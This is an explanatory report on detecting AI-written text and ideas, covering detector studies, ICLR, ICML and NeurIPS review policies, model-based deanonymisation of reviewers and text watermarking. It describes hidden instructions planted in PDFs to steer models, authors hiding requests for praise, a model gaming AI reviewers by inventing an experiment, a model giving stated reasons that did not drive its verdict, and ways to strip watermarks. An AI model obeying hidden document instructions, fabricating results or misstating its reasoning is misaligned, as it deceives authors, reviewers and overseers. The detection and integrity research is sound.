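The wording of the question also affects the answer. When asked only who had the ideas, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly attributed them to a machine in 36% of texts with human ideas and machine prose. That fell to 3% when the prompt included definitions, a request for structured reasoning and a separate question about the prose. An editor who just asks "Is this AI?", as *Granta* did, may therefore get an answer about the prose and mistake it for one about the ideas.

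### From stories to arguments

There is good evidence from nonfiction that these tools can recognise human ideas in machine prose. When a model rewrote student essays without changing their content, IdeaLens flagged 2.6% of them and Pangram flagged 94%. Desai and colleagues' documents also include peer reviews and research abstracts that models had rewritten. A journal that allows language editing but requires authors to make their own arguments could use such a tool to avoid accusing people who only had their English corrected.

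All 50 test cases were stories, so they don't show whether a machine's argument can be detected in a person's prose. A storyteller can choose almost any plot, so a stock plot may reveal that a model chose it. The facts limit an argument much more. If an experiment has no control group, a good referee and a good model will both produce that objection, so the objection doesn't show which of them it came from.

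People who borrow an argument may also improve it. IdeaLens missed 16 of the 50 stories, and 12 of those contained fantasy or speculative elements. The writers of the missed stories had generally followed the outline but added their own events or details. When the researchers gave IdeaLens the full text instead of an outline, it flagged only 6% of the stories, perhaps because the full text contained more of those additions. A student who adds a local example and two caveats to a model's argument would be adding the kind of content that IdeaLens associates with people. It is debatable whether the result should still count as the model's argument.

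In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) report that leading classifiers had difficulty distinguishing human from machine research ideas after repeated paraphrasing. This gives some further reason for caution, although they tested models from before the large improvements of 2026.

A dispute in August 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a text by who had its ideas. Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller readily agreed that he had used AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, replied that what matters is whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument", and that nobody could doubt it was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. But someone can sincerely hold an opinion for which a model supplied the argument, and Gigot offered no drafts or chat records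 to show that the argument was Druckenmiller's own.

IdeaLens gave a 98% probability that the ideas in that article came from a machine. This number is easy to misread, because how often such flags are correct depends on how many AI-written opinion pieces contain only a machine's ideas. IdeaLens catches about 91% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flags about 5% of human texts that a model has edited. If half of all AI-written opinion pieces contained only a machine's ideas, about 95% of its flags on them would be correct, but if only one in ten did, about two thirds would be. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth for articles by famous investors, and Rajendhran and colleagues say that the score is not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote the piece.

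IdeaLens also has practical limits. It labels all the ideas in a document as either human or AI, so it cannot show that a referee thought of four objections and took the fifth from an AI. Its outlines vary between runs. Over five runs, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents but for only about half of those scoring near the cut-off. On stories by four newer models, its detection rate fell from 97% to between 51% and 79%.

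### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An overseer needs reasons for a verdict before acting on it. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) describe a professor who accuses a student because a detector returned "95% AI", then cannot defend the accusation at a hearing. Some tools produce a score and then use a separate method to work out which words contributed to it, but Creo and Ranganath warn that such explanations can misrepresent how the detector reached its score. Their own detector, TELL, marks suspicious passages and gives a reason for each before reaching a verdict.

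Reasons given before the verdict can influence it, but they may not be what decided it. TELL also learned what an explanation looks like partly from examples that GPT-5.5 wrote after comparing human texts with AI-edited versions. Further training rewarded correct verdicts and raised TELL's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.93. In a comparison that drew on human annotations, TELL's explanations won 72% of the time on average for qualities such as concreteness and plausibility. But a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict may do more harm than a bare score, because people are more likely to believe it.

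In about one in ten of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was too old to be AI-generated. Desai and colleagues tested this reason by changing every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts changed on either question, no more than when they reran the same prompt. Dates had therefore rarely decided the verdict, although Opus 5.5 cited them as evidence. This doesn't prove that the explanations were false, since a judge with several sufficient reasons can lose one and still reach the same conclusion. But an accused writer who refuted the argument about the date would not have changed the verdict. DeepSeek's model did depend on dates, and it changed 29 of its verdicts on who had the ideas to AI.

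A reader can check some of a model's explanation against the story. Fable 5.2 correctly judged that one TwiceTold story, about a lantern and a firefly, had machine ideas and human prose. As evidence of machine ideas, it cited stock choices and a stated moral that begins "From that day on". As evidence of human prose, it cited mistakes such as "mistook greatness with size". A reader can find both phrases in the story but can't tell from it whether models end stories with a moral more often than people do, and human fables have ended that way for centuries.

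TELL's explanations have the same weakness. In a passage about computer networks, TELL correctly flagged that the text gives one of two servers the roles of both server and client, then assigns the client's role to the other. An examiner would want to know about this contradiction. But students contradict themselves too, so the examiner would need to know how often students and AI each make such mistakes before treating one as evidence of AI. The output of Burrows's Delta is less persuasive, but an examiner can audit it more easily.

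A model's explanation for its attribution is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask a writer than for deciding whether to punish them. If the explanation for attributing an essay's central argument to AI is that its examples are generic, an examiner can ask the student for a better example and see whether they understand the argument. The student's answer is informative even if the attribution was really based on something else.

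### When models judge models

*Granta*'s use of Claude also raises the question of whether a model favours, or fails to notice, its own writing. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each write 1,000 texts and then judge all the models' texts alongside 1,000 human ones. Some models did slightly better on their own writing and others slightly worse.

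The quality of the judge mattered much more. Models from 2023 and early 2024 labeled almost everything human and were right 52% of the time. The next generation wrongly labeled many human texts as machine-written. The 2026 models averaged 94%, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 99% on texts that were either fully human or fully machine-written. In Desai and colleagues' sample, where a third of the documents were human texts that a model had written up or edited, Gemini was right about who wrote the prose only 82% of the time.

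Yuan and colleagues also found that models applied the same clues inconsistently, citing coherence as evidence both for and against a human author. Specific detail sometimes led the models to mistake machine text for human writing. Claude had used that clue when it suggested that the oddly specific passages in Nazir's story might be the human part.

Asking a second model may add little. Desai and colleagues found that different models mostly cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, although they agreed less about which piece was decisive. Agreement between models may therefore reflect a shared assumption, as it can when readers all distrust the word "delve".

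It is also becoming harder to find an independent standard to check them against. For news articles published in November 2026, Desai and colleagues had to use Pangram's verdicts as the reference. Fable 5.2 flagged 1.8% of the articles that Pangram had classified as human, and either could be wrong about those articles. IdeaLens likewise learned from Pangram's labels, using outlines that Gemini had written. TwiceTold is valuable despite its size because its researchers knew where each story's ideas and words came from.

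### What the same prompt reveals about the writer

With small changes to the prompt, models can also name the person who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that had never been public. Given one review at a time, with no web search and no list of candidates, Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Opus 5.5 did so for 49% and DeepSeek's model for 5%. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped run the conference's reviewing, ran the tests himself under ethical approval so that no other researcher on the team saw the reviews.

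Fable 5.2 can also identify writers who aren't famous. It gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. It did best with people whose writing it had probably seen often in training. Among the ICML reviewers, it identified the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown.

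The model's errors do little to protect referees, because its confidence shows which answers are likely to be right. On public texts, about a quarter of Fable 5.2's answers had a reported confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right. A scientist who wanted to retaliate against a harsh referee could act only on the confident answers.

Ideas help to identify people as well as machines. For 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Fable 5.2's guesses about ICML reviewers tended to be right when its explanations cited technical reasoning or earlier research, and wrong when they cited the review's layout. Reviewers can disguise their style more easily than they can hide which problems they notice and which papers they know.

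Rewording a text only partly protects its author from being identified. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon reword texts to hide the author's style without changing the content. For reviews volunteered by six people, this cut the rate at which Opus 5.5 and Argon named the author from about 41% to 15%. For stories by very familiar authors, Opus 5.5 still named the author about four times in five. Models rarely refused to try to identify authors, and deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

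If honest referees write their own reviews, a model may reveal their names to the people they criticise. Having a model reword the reviews reduces that risk, but a prose detector may then flag them for using AI. An editor who pastes an anonymous review into a chatbot to check whether a person wrote it may also learn who that person is, because the same text can reveal both.

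## Peer review at ICLR and ICML in 2026

Two of the largest machine-learning conferences of 2026 had to deal with reviewers who seemed to be delegating their work to language models. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received about 19,500 papers and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) about 24,700, and each collected more than 75,000 reviews. Conferences in this field fill much of the role that journals fill in other fields. Volunteers review full papers, and an area chair, usually a more senior researcher, oversees each paper's reviews and recommends a decision.

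### Suspicious reviews at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, and in November 2025 authors began sharing the strangest ones. One author received 40 questions from a single reviewer. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post, collects other examples. One reviewer complained of too much empty space, probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Another pasted in a chatbot's reply, including its introductory remarks. The pasted reply is close to proof that the reviewer used a model, but the other examples are weaker evidence, since a tired human can also overlook a figure or ask too many questions.

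The computer scientist Graham Neubig then offered a bounty for an analysis of all the reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's EditLens detector labelled 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-written. The detector found some sign of AI, including light editing, in more than half.

Pangram sells this detector, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. But Emi also ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022. It labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully machine-written. Even if the true false positive rate for the "fully machine-written" label were one in 1,000, fewer than 80 of the 15,899 flags would be false positives.

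It is less clear what the flagged reviewers had done. The reviews from 2022 can't show how EditLens treats a reviewer's own criticisms after ChatGPT has written them up. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram usually flags text that a model wrote from a person's outline, so some of the 15,899 reviews may contain a reviewer's own judgment, written up by a model. ICLR allowed reviewers to use models to improve their grammar and clarity if they disclosed it.

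Emi argues that reviewers were also outsourcing their judgment, because reviews with more AI-generated text gave higher scores on average, and help with wording alone should not have changed the scores. This doesn't quite follow, because the reviewers who used AI may have been more generous or been assigned better papers. Earlier analyses had also found AI reviews to be harsher, according to the same blog post. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) provide better support for Emi's claim in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They had two models review 60 ICLR papers from scratch, and the models gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1 out of 10, compared with 4.3 from the conference's reviewers.

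The flagged reviews were also longer, averaging 507 words against 424 for the rest. Emi attributes this to padding that wastes authors' time.

Baumann and colleagues checked Pangram's labels against 58 cases in which authors had accused a particular review of being AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews (86%) fully machine-written and two fully human, compared with 21% of all reviews labelled fully machine-written. However, Pangram had published its labels online, so some authors may have looked up a review before complaining about it. The complaints also can't show how many honest reviewers Pangram wrongly flagged without anyone noticing.

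### ICLR's response

The day after Emi's post, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to decide which reviews to examine. It would penalise a reviewer only if a senior member of the committee found concrete evidence of a problem, such as false claims or invented references. The penalty could include rejecting the reviewer's own papers.

The ICLR organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written (ICLR, 2026). Area chairs were to treat the flag as one aspect of a review's quality, much as they would a suspiciously short review. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in the reviewer pool. The organisers did not want to punish someone whose judgments were reasonable just because a model had helped with the writing.

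This protects reviewers from losing their papers over a detector's mistake. But readers of moral arguments agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, so an area chair who knows a review was flagged may still find its criticism less convincing.

### Hidden phrases at ICML

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned them from every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy for their papers, and did so for 29% of papers.

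To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of every submission. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added text to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the paper to a model and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would probably contain the phrases.

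The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to work under the ban. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because each had the phrases in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires authors to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for each submission, and 398 of the 506 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The organisers rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions. Many of these papers presumably had co-authors who had broken no rule.

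### Why a chance match is so unlikely

There are about 14 billion ways to choose two phrases from 170,000. Suppose an honest reviewer's text happens to contain exactly two phrases from the dictionary. The chance that they are the two hidden in that paper is less than one in ten billion. If all of the conference's roughly 80,000 reviews were like this, the expected number of chance matches would be

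$$80{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000008$$

Real reviews may contain more dictionary phrases than that. A review with six phrases contains 15 possible pairs, so a match is 15 times as likely. Even if every review had six, the expected number of chance matches would be at most 0.00012. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged any review written under the ban.

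This calculation doesn't depend on whether the reviewer writes like a machine. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, the work behind ICML's method, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out that a detector based on style can wrongly flag the same person repeatedly, because that person's style stays the same. It can also become less reliable as people pick up habits from the machine text they read. A random phrase has neither problem, because the organisers draw it without reference to anyone's writing.

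At this scale, the number of possible phrases strongly affects how many human reviews match by chance. Rao and colleagues tested simpler instructions, such as telling the model to start with a particular opening or cite an invented paper. The table shows how many chance matches to expect among 80,000 human reviews if each review contained exactly one of the possible choices.

| Hidden instruction | Possible choices | Expected chance matches |
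|---|---|---|
| Start with a set opening | 1,200 | 67 |
| Start with an invented citation | 109,989 | 0.7 |
| Include two phrases, as at ICML | About 14 billion | Less than 0.00001 |

Rao and colleagues also worked out how to handle human reviews that contain many of the possible phrases. Before looking up which phrase went with which paper, they set aside the reviews and phrases that overlap most, until the expected number of chance matches falls below a chosen limit. The more common Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk equally among all reviews. With 80,000 reviews and a 5% limit on the risk of any false accusation, each test would need an error rate below one in 1.6 million. The citation test can guarantee only one in 109,989, so it could not flag anyone with that correction.

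A person could still find the hidden text and mention it in a review, for example to warn the area chair, so the organisers had someone read every flagged review.

### What the phrases missed

Agarwal and colleagues accept that the method may catch only some of the most careless cases. A reviewer could find and delete the instruction, or edit the phrases out. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Some models also failed to follow the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests. A reviewer who asked a model for criticisms and then wrote them up without its help would probably go undetected too.

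Many reviewers seem to have broken the ban without being caught. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, anonymously surveyed 1,486 ICML reviewers and area chairs after reviewing ended. Of the reviewers who had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. Based on the preferences that Kim and colleagues report, about 3,200 to 11,600 main-track reviewers worked under the ban, so the 506 whom the phrases caught were roughly 4% to 16% of them. The survey also covered milder uses, such as polishing, and its respondents may not have been typical.

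Pangram's results suggest even wider use of language models. It rated 52% of reviews written under the ban as human, compared with 37% under the permissive policy. If its error rates on ICLR reviews from 2022 also apply to these reviews, false positives explain very little of the other 48%. Permitted grammar checkers may explain more, since many now rely on language models.

### An estimate and an accusation

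Pangram's figure for ICLR is good evidence that machine-written reviews were common, because an estimate can allow for errors. If a detector flags a share $r$ of all reviews, has a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$, the share that is really machine-written is

$$b = \frac{r - F}{T - F}$$

The table applies this to ICLR, supposing that the detector catches 90% of machine-written reviews.

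| False positive rate | Estimated share machine-written | Honest reviewers' reviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23% | About 60 |
| 1% | 22% | About 590 |

A tenfold increase in the false positive rate hardly changes the estimate, but it adds more than 500 false accusations. The labels don't show which accusations are false, so a reviewer who denies using AI has no way to resolve the dispute.

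By contrast, ICML's phrases are close to conclusive evidence against a named reviewer. They can't show how common the practice was, because nobody knows what share of offenders they caught, so the 1% figure is only a minimum.

The phrases prove only that a model processed the paper and that some of its output ended up in the review. Someone who wrote a full review and then asked a model to polish it with the PDF attached could have triggered the same match. A match was enough to show a violation of the total ban, but would not have been enough under the permissive policy, which allowed such polishing. ICML penalised only reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) had acknowledged in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that allowing polishing would rule out some ways of detecting violations. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive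 policy admitted to at least one use that it prohibited.

### Two disputes at NeurIPS

A third large machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, did use Pangram's scores against named people, though against authors rather than reviewers. Its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new results, required authors to write the text substantially themselves and use AI only for tasks like copy-editing. In June 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it was rejecting 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without the usual right of appeal. It gave authors about two weeks to show that another 123 submissions had followed the rule.

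Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the share it flags. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 43% of submissions scored at least 90%. To reduce false positives, the track chairs cut the passages to about 100 words, so that a few machine-written sentences would not cause a whole page to be flagged. Only 13% of submissions then scored at least 90%. The chairs rejected these papers, as well as some with lower scores where there was other evidence, such as a false declaration that the authors had not used AI.

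None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022 had even half of its text flagged. The evidence on copy-editing is weaker because the chairs tested permitted uses on passages from only ten papers. Pangram flagged none of these passages, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial error rate. A long paper may not provide many independent checks either, because if a model copy-edits the whole text, whatever misleads the detector on one page may mislead it on every page.

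Authors who could appeal had to provide a version history showing that the paper's substance existed before the AI edits and that a person had checked the text afterwards. The chairs argued that authors should bear this burden because machine-written text leaves reviewers to work out whether anyone verified it. This is a reasonable way to divide the work in future, but an innocent author who had kept no drafts might be unable to prove their innocence.

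NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found a hidden instruction after converting a PDF to a Word document. Auer thought the authors had planted it to manipulate the review and initially rejected the paper. His mistake was understandable, since some authors do hide requests for praise, which ICLR treats as attempted collusion. Auer thinks that setting traps for reviewers damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replies that researchers at ICML overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted reviews.

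The statistical guarantee may also be weaker at NeurIPS. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. One of the phrases The Transmitter quotes is "The claims of the paper", which a human could easily write. If every paper carried the same ordinary phrases, a match would be much weaker evidence than at ICML. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

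### What the rules protect

These rules serve several purposes, and whether a model wrote a review's wording matters differently for each. One purpose is confidentiality, which is why NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots. Hidden phrases are good evidence of a breach because they show that a model processed the file, but a prose detector's result is poor evidence because a model can polish a reviewer's notes without access to the paper.

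Honest authorship is another concern. ICLR required disclosure of model use on the principle that people should acknowledge every contribution to their work. ICML's permissive policy gave less weight to who wrote the sentences than to who supplied the ideas. It allowed a model to reword a review but prohibited "delegation of judgement and critique".

If the only purpose is to get useful reviews, there is a good case for ignoring their origin. A sound objection helps the authors whoever thought of it, and a careless human review does harm. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a deliberately added flaw, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. Baumann and colleagues describe a trial at another conference, AAAI, in which participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. But they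 also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and more nitpicking.

ICML's experiment also seems to support judging quality. The organisers assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores differed by about 0.01. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better, by 0.08 on a five-point range, partly because of their length. But many people ignored the ban, and many exceeded the limited permission, so the experiment did not compare human reviews with machine reviews.

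Judging reviews only by their quality takes a lot of work. According to Emi, the economist Alex Imas, whose tests of detectors appeared earlier, argues that checking whether an AI review is any good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* describes building a tool that writes hostile reviews and trying it on a paper that NeurIPS had chosen for an oral presentation. The resulting review looked plausible enough to have got the paper rejected. An area chair with dozens of reviews to read might not notice that its objections were empty.

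### When reviewers share a model

A stronger reason to care about provenance is that a conference asks several people to review each paper because they make different mistakes. Suppose four reviewers have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is $\rho$. Averaging $n$ such scores is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

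| Correlation between errors | Four reviewers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 independent reviewers |
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

If all four reviewers paste in the same model's opinion, the area chair gets little more information than one review would give, but may take their agreement as strong confirmation. Checking the quality of each review separately won't reveal this, since each may be good. The problem was already possible at ICLR, where at least 1,850 papers had two or more reviews that Pangram labelled fully machine-written.

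Baumann and colleagues found that two models' scores for the same 60 papers correlated at 0.49, while human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.14. Shared errors could explain the models' agreement, but so could greater accuracy. If the models were just better at judging what people judge, their scores should correlate with human scores at about $\sqrt{0.14 \times 0.49}$, or 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.15, which suggests that the models partly agreed about something else. This evidence is weak, because there were only 60 papers and one of the two models did reach 0.26.

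In the real ICLR reviews, the similarity was much less striking. Baumann and colleagues measured how alike reviews of different papers were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Fully machine-written reviews averaged 0.486 and the others 0.467. The gap shrank when they compared reviews of similar length. Reviewers probably used different models and prompts, and some may have supplied their own criticisms.

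Shared errors are also easier to exploit, because a trick that works on a model may work on every reviewer who relies on it, while flattering one human reviewer doesn't sway the others. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers to get higher scores from AI reviewers, without new experiments, for about 25 cents a paper. Scores from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. In one case, the rewriting model invented an experiment and its results.

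Greater accuracy can make up for a lack of independence, however. Human reviewers disagree so much that, in an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected with different reviewers. Four model-written reviews whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as good as four independent human reviews if each model-written review has 40% of the error variance of a human one. It is hard to test whether models are that accurate, because there is no agreed measure of a paper's quality.

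Baumann and colleagues compared review scores with ICLR's final decisions. Among 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, average human scores predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.82, and average AI scores with an AUROC of 0.71. Part of the gap arose because most papers had more human reviews to average. Among papers with at least two of each, the AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.75. Area chairs also read the reviews before making their recommendations, and ICLR had told them which reviews its detectors had flagged. If they gave those reviews less weight, AI scores would predict decisions less well than human scores even if they were just as accurate.

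Protecting independence would also require knowing where the ideas came from, which a prose detector can't show. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, for its 2027 conference, comes closer to showing this. Reviewers who use a model must also submit the assessment they wrote beforehand and their exchanges with the model, and ICLR treats a substantial mismatch with the final review as misrepresentation. Senior area chairs and program chairs could then see which criticisms came from the reviewer, unless the reviewer had retyped a first assessment from a model.

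## Watermarks, labels and records of origin

ICML's hidden phrases were strong evidence because the organisers had planted them and knew what to look for. An AI company can similarly mark everything its model writes by steering the choice of words into a pattern that readers don't notice but someone with a secret key can test for. EU law has required AI companies to mark their models' output since August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's method for text.

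### How a "green list" watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It adds three steps each time the model is about to produce a token:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
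3. The software raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount δ, then picks a token at random as usual.

The lists change from one token to the next. "Grey" may be green after "and" but red after "was", so a reader can't spot the watermark by looking for words that appear unusually often.

The boost multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by $e^\delta$, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. If a green token and a red token each had a 50% chance, the green one now has 88%. But if a red token had a 99.9% chance because nothing else would make sense, it still has more than 99%. The watermark therefore rarely leads the model to produce a bad token, and it leaves almost no trace where only one token was likely.

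To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. They don't need the model itself. Text written without the key contains green tokens only by chance, so $N$ tokens should include about $\gamma N$ green ones. The test measures how far the actual count, $G$, is above that number, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)N}}$$

If each word counts as one token and γ is 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7.07. For a text with 130 green words, $z$ is 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.24. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

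If someone then replaces half the words without knowing the key, the 100 surviving words should include 65 green ones and the 100 new words about 50. The expected count is 115, and $z$ falls to 2.12. About one unmarked text in 50 would score that high, so a university that treated 2.12 as proof would wrongly accuse about 200 of every 10,000 honest students.

Even 2.12 assumes that the replaced words form one continuous block. A word's colour depends on the word before it, so changing one word also scrambles the colour of the next. If someone replaces half the words at random throughout the text, only about a quarter of the words keep both their place and their original neighbour. These are the expected scores for three lengths of text:

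| Words | Unchanged | Half replaced, in one block | Half replaced, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 4.24 | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| 800 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 2.12 |

The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text must be four times as long to double its score. An overseer who requires a $z$ of at least 4 would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000. With a watermark of this strength, a text needs about 180 unchanged words to have an even chance of reaching that cut-off.

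As with ICML's phrases, this false positive rate doesn't depend on writing style, so people writing in a second language are no more likely to be falsely flagged. The calculation assumes that each word is drawn independently. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a careful tester counts each repeated sequence only once.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. A green-list watermark makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities. SynthID-Text, in the form meant to preserve quality, changes only the source of the randomness used to pick words.

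It does this with a small knockout tournament. Suppose the model thinks "grey" and "overcast" equally likely. The software draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities, and the same word can come up twice. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The key is as likely to favour one word as the other, so over many contexts each still appears half the time. But the winners' scores are higher than chance would produce. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for word $i$, the winner's average score after one round is

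$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

Unmarked text has an average score of 0.5. In watermarked text, an even choice between two words raises the expected score to 0.625, while a word to which the model assigns 99% probability raises it to 0.505. The full method runs several rounds with different scores, which yields more evidence from each word.

Anthropic reports that watermarking had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing in its internal tests. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers from its Gemini models and found no significant difference. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, gives an error rate or a minimum text length, so outsiders can't work out how reliable a positive result for Claude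 is.

By early December 2026 the help page listed 19 Claude models whose text is watermarked worldwide. Six older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. At the least random setting, a model always picks its most probable word, so the watermark key cannot affect the choice.

### What a mark shows, and what its absence shows

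Short texts are hard to watermark because they offer too few word choices. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the law, exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Many forum comments are shorter than that. Predictable text is also hard to mark. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the only suitable next word is "Mathematica". Computer code usually carries less of a mark for the same reason.

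Rewriting text weakens its watermark, just as it weakens the evidence that detectors use. Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and says it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable for the wording, but the ideas still come from the model. A referee who rewrites Claude's criticisms in her own words will pass a watermark test, even though the editor wanted her own judgment of the paper.

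The reverse problem affects people who use Claude only to fix their language. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude marks text it has merely proofread, which the law exempts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same worry about press releases that people write themselves and Claude tidies up. Anthropic answers that the mark can only be in words Claude chose, and a few corrected commas may be too little to detect. This seems to settle the worry about proofreading, but not about translation. The European Commission counts translation among the minor alterations that need no mark, yet Claude chooses every word of a translation, and Anthropic confirms that its translations carry the watermark. A scholar who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will submit a text that tests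 as Claude's, even if every idea in it is hers. The law doesn't require a mark on such text, but the exemption doesn't forbid one.

A test for Claude's mark also finds nothing in text by other companies' models, which have their own keys and sometimes their own methods. An overseer who doesn't know which model to suspect has to run a test for each, and every extra test raises the chance of a false positive. Ten tests that each wrongly flag one text in 30,000 would together wrongly flag about one in 3,000. Signatories of the European Commission's code have until 2 February 2027 to make their tests work together, for example by adding a public signal that shows which company's test to use. None of this helps with openly available models, because someone who runs one on their own computer controls the software that picks the words and can leave the watermark out.

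The public can't run Claude's text test. Anthropic offers it in a private preview to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with some companies that need to check their own output. The code permits this restriction for plain text because an unreliable result could mislead an untrained user. The restriction also helps security, because anyone who could test freely could keep rewording a text until the mark disappeared. But if a university tests a student's essay, the student can't repeat the test. It's also unclear whether a volunteer forum moderator qualifies for access.

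For these reasons, a missing mark is weak evidence of human authorship. Suppose models wrote 500 of 1,000 essays, and the available tests find marks in 300 of the model-written essays. The other 700 essays include 200 written by models, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a model wrote an essay only from 50% to 29%.

### Two duties under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that publish what those systems write. Providers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, and must make the mark detectable. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on the article that the mark must come with a working test. The method must also be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with others, as far as technically feasible.

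Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes an amending law that changed the dates shortly before the duty began. The law took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems launched from 2 August had to comply immediately, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. Both dates have now passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

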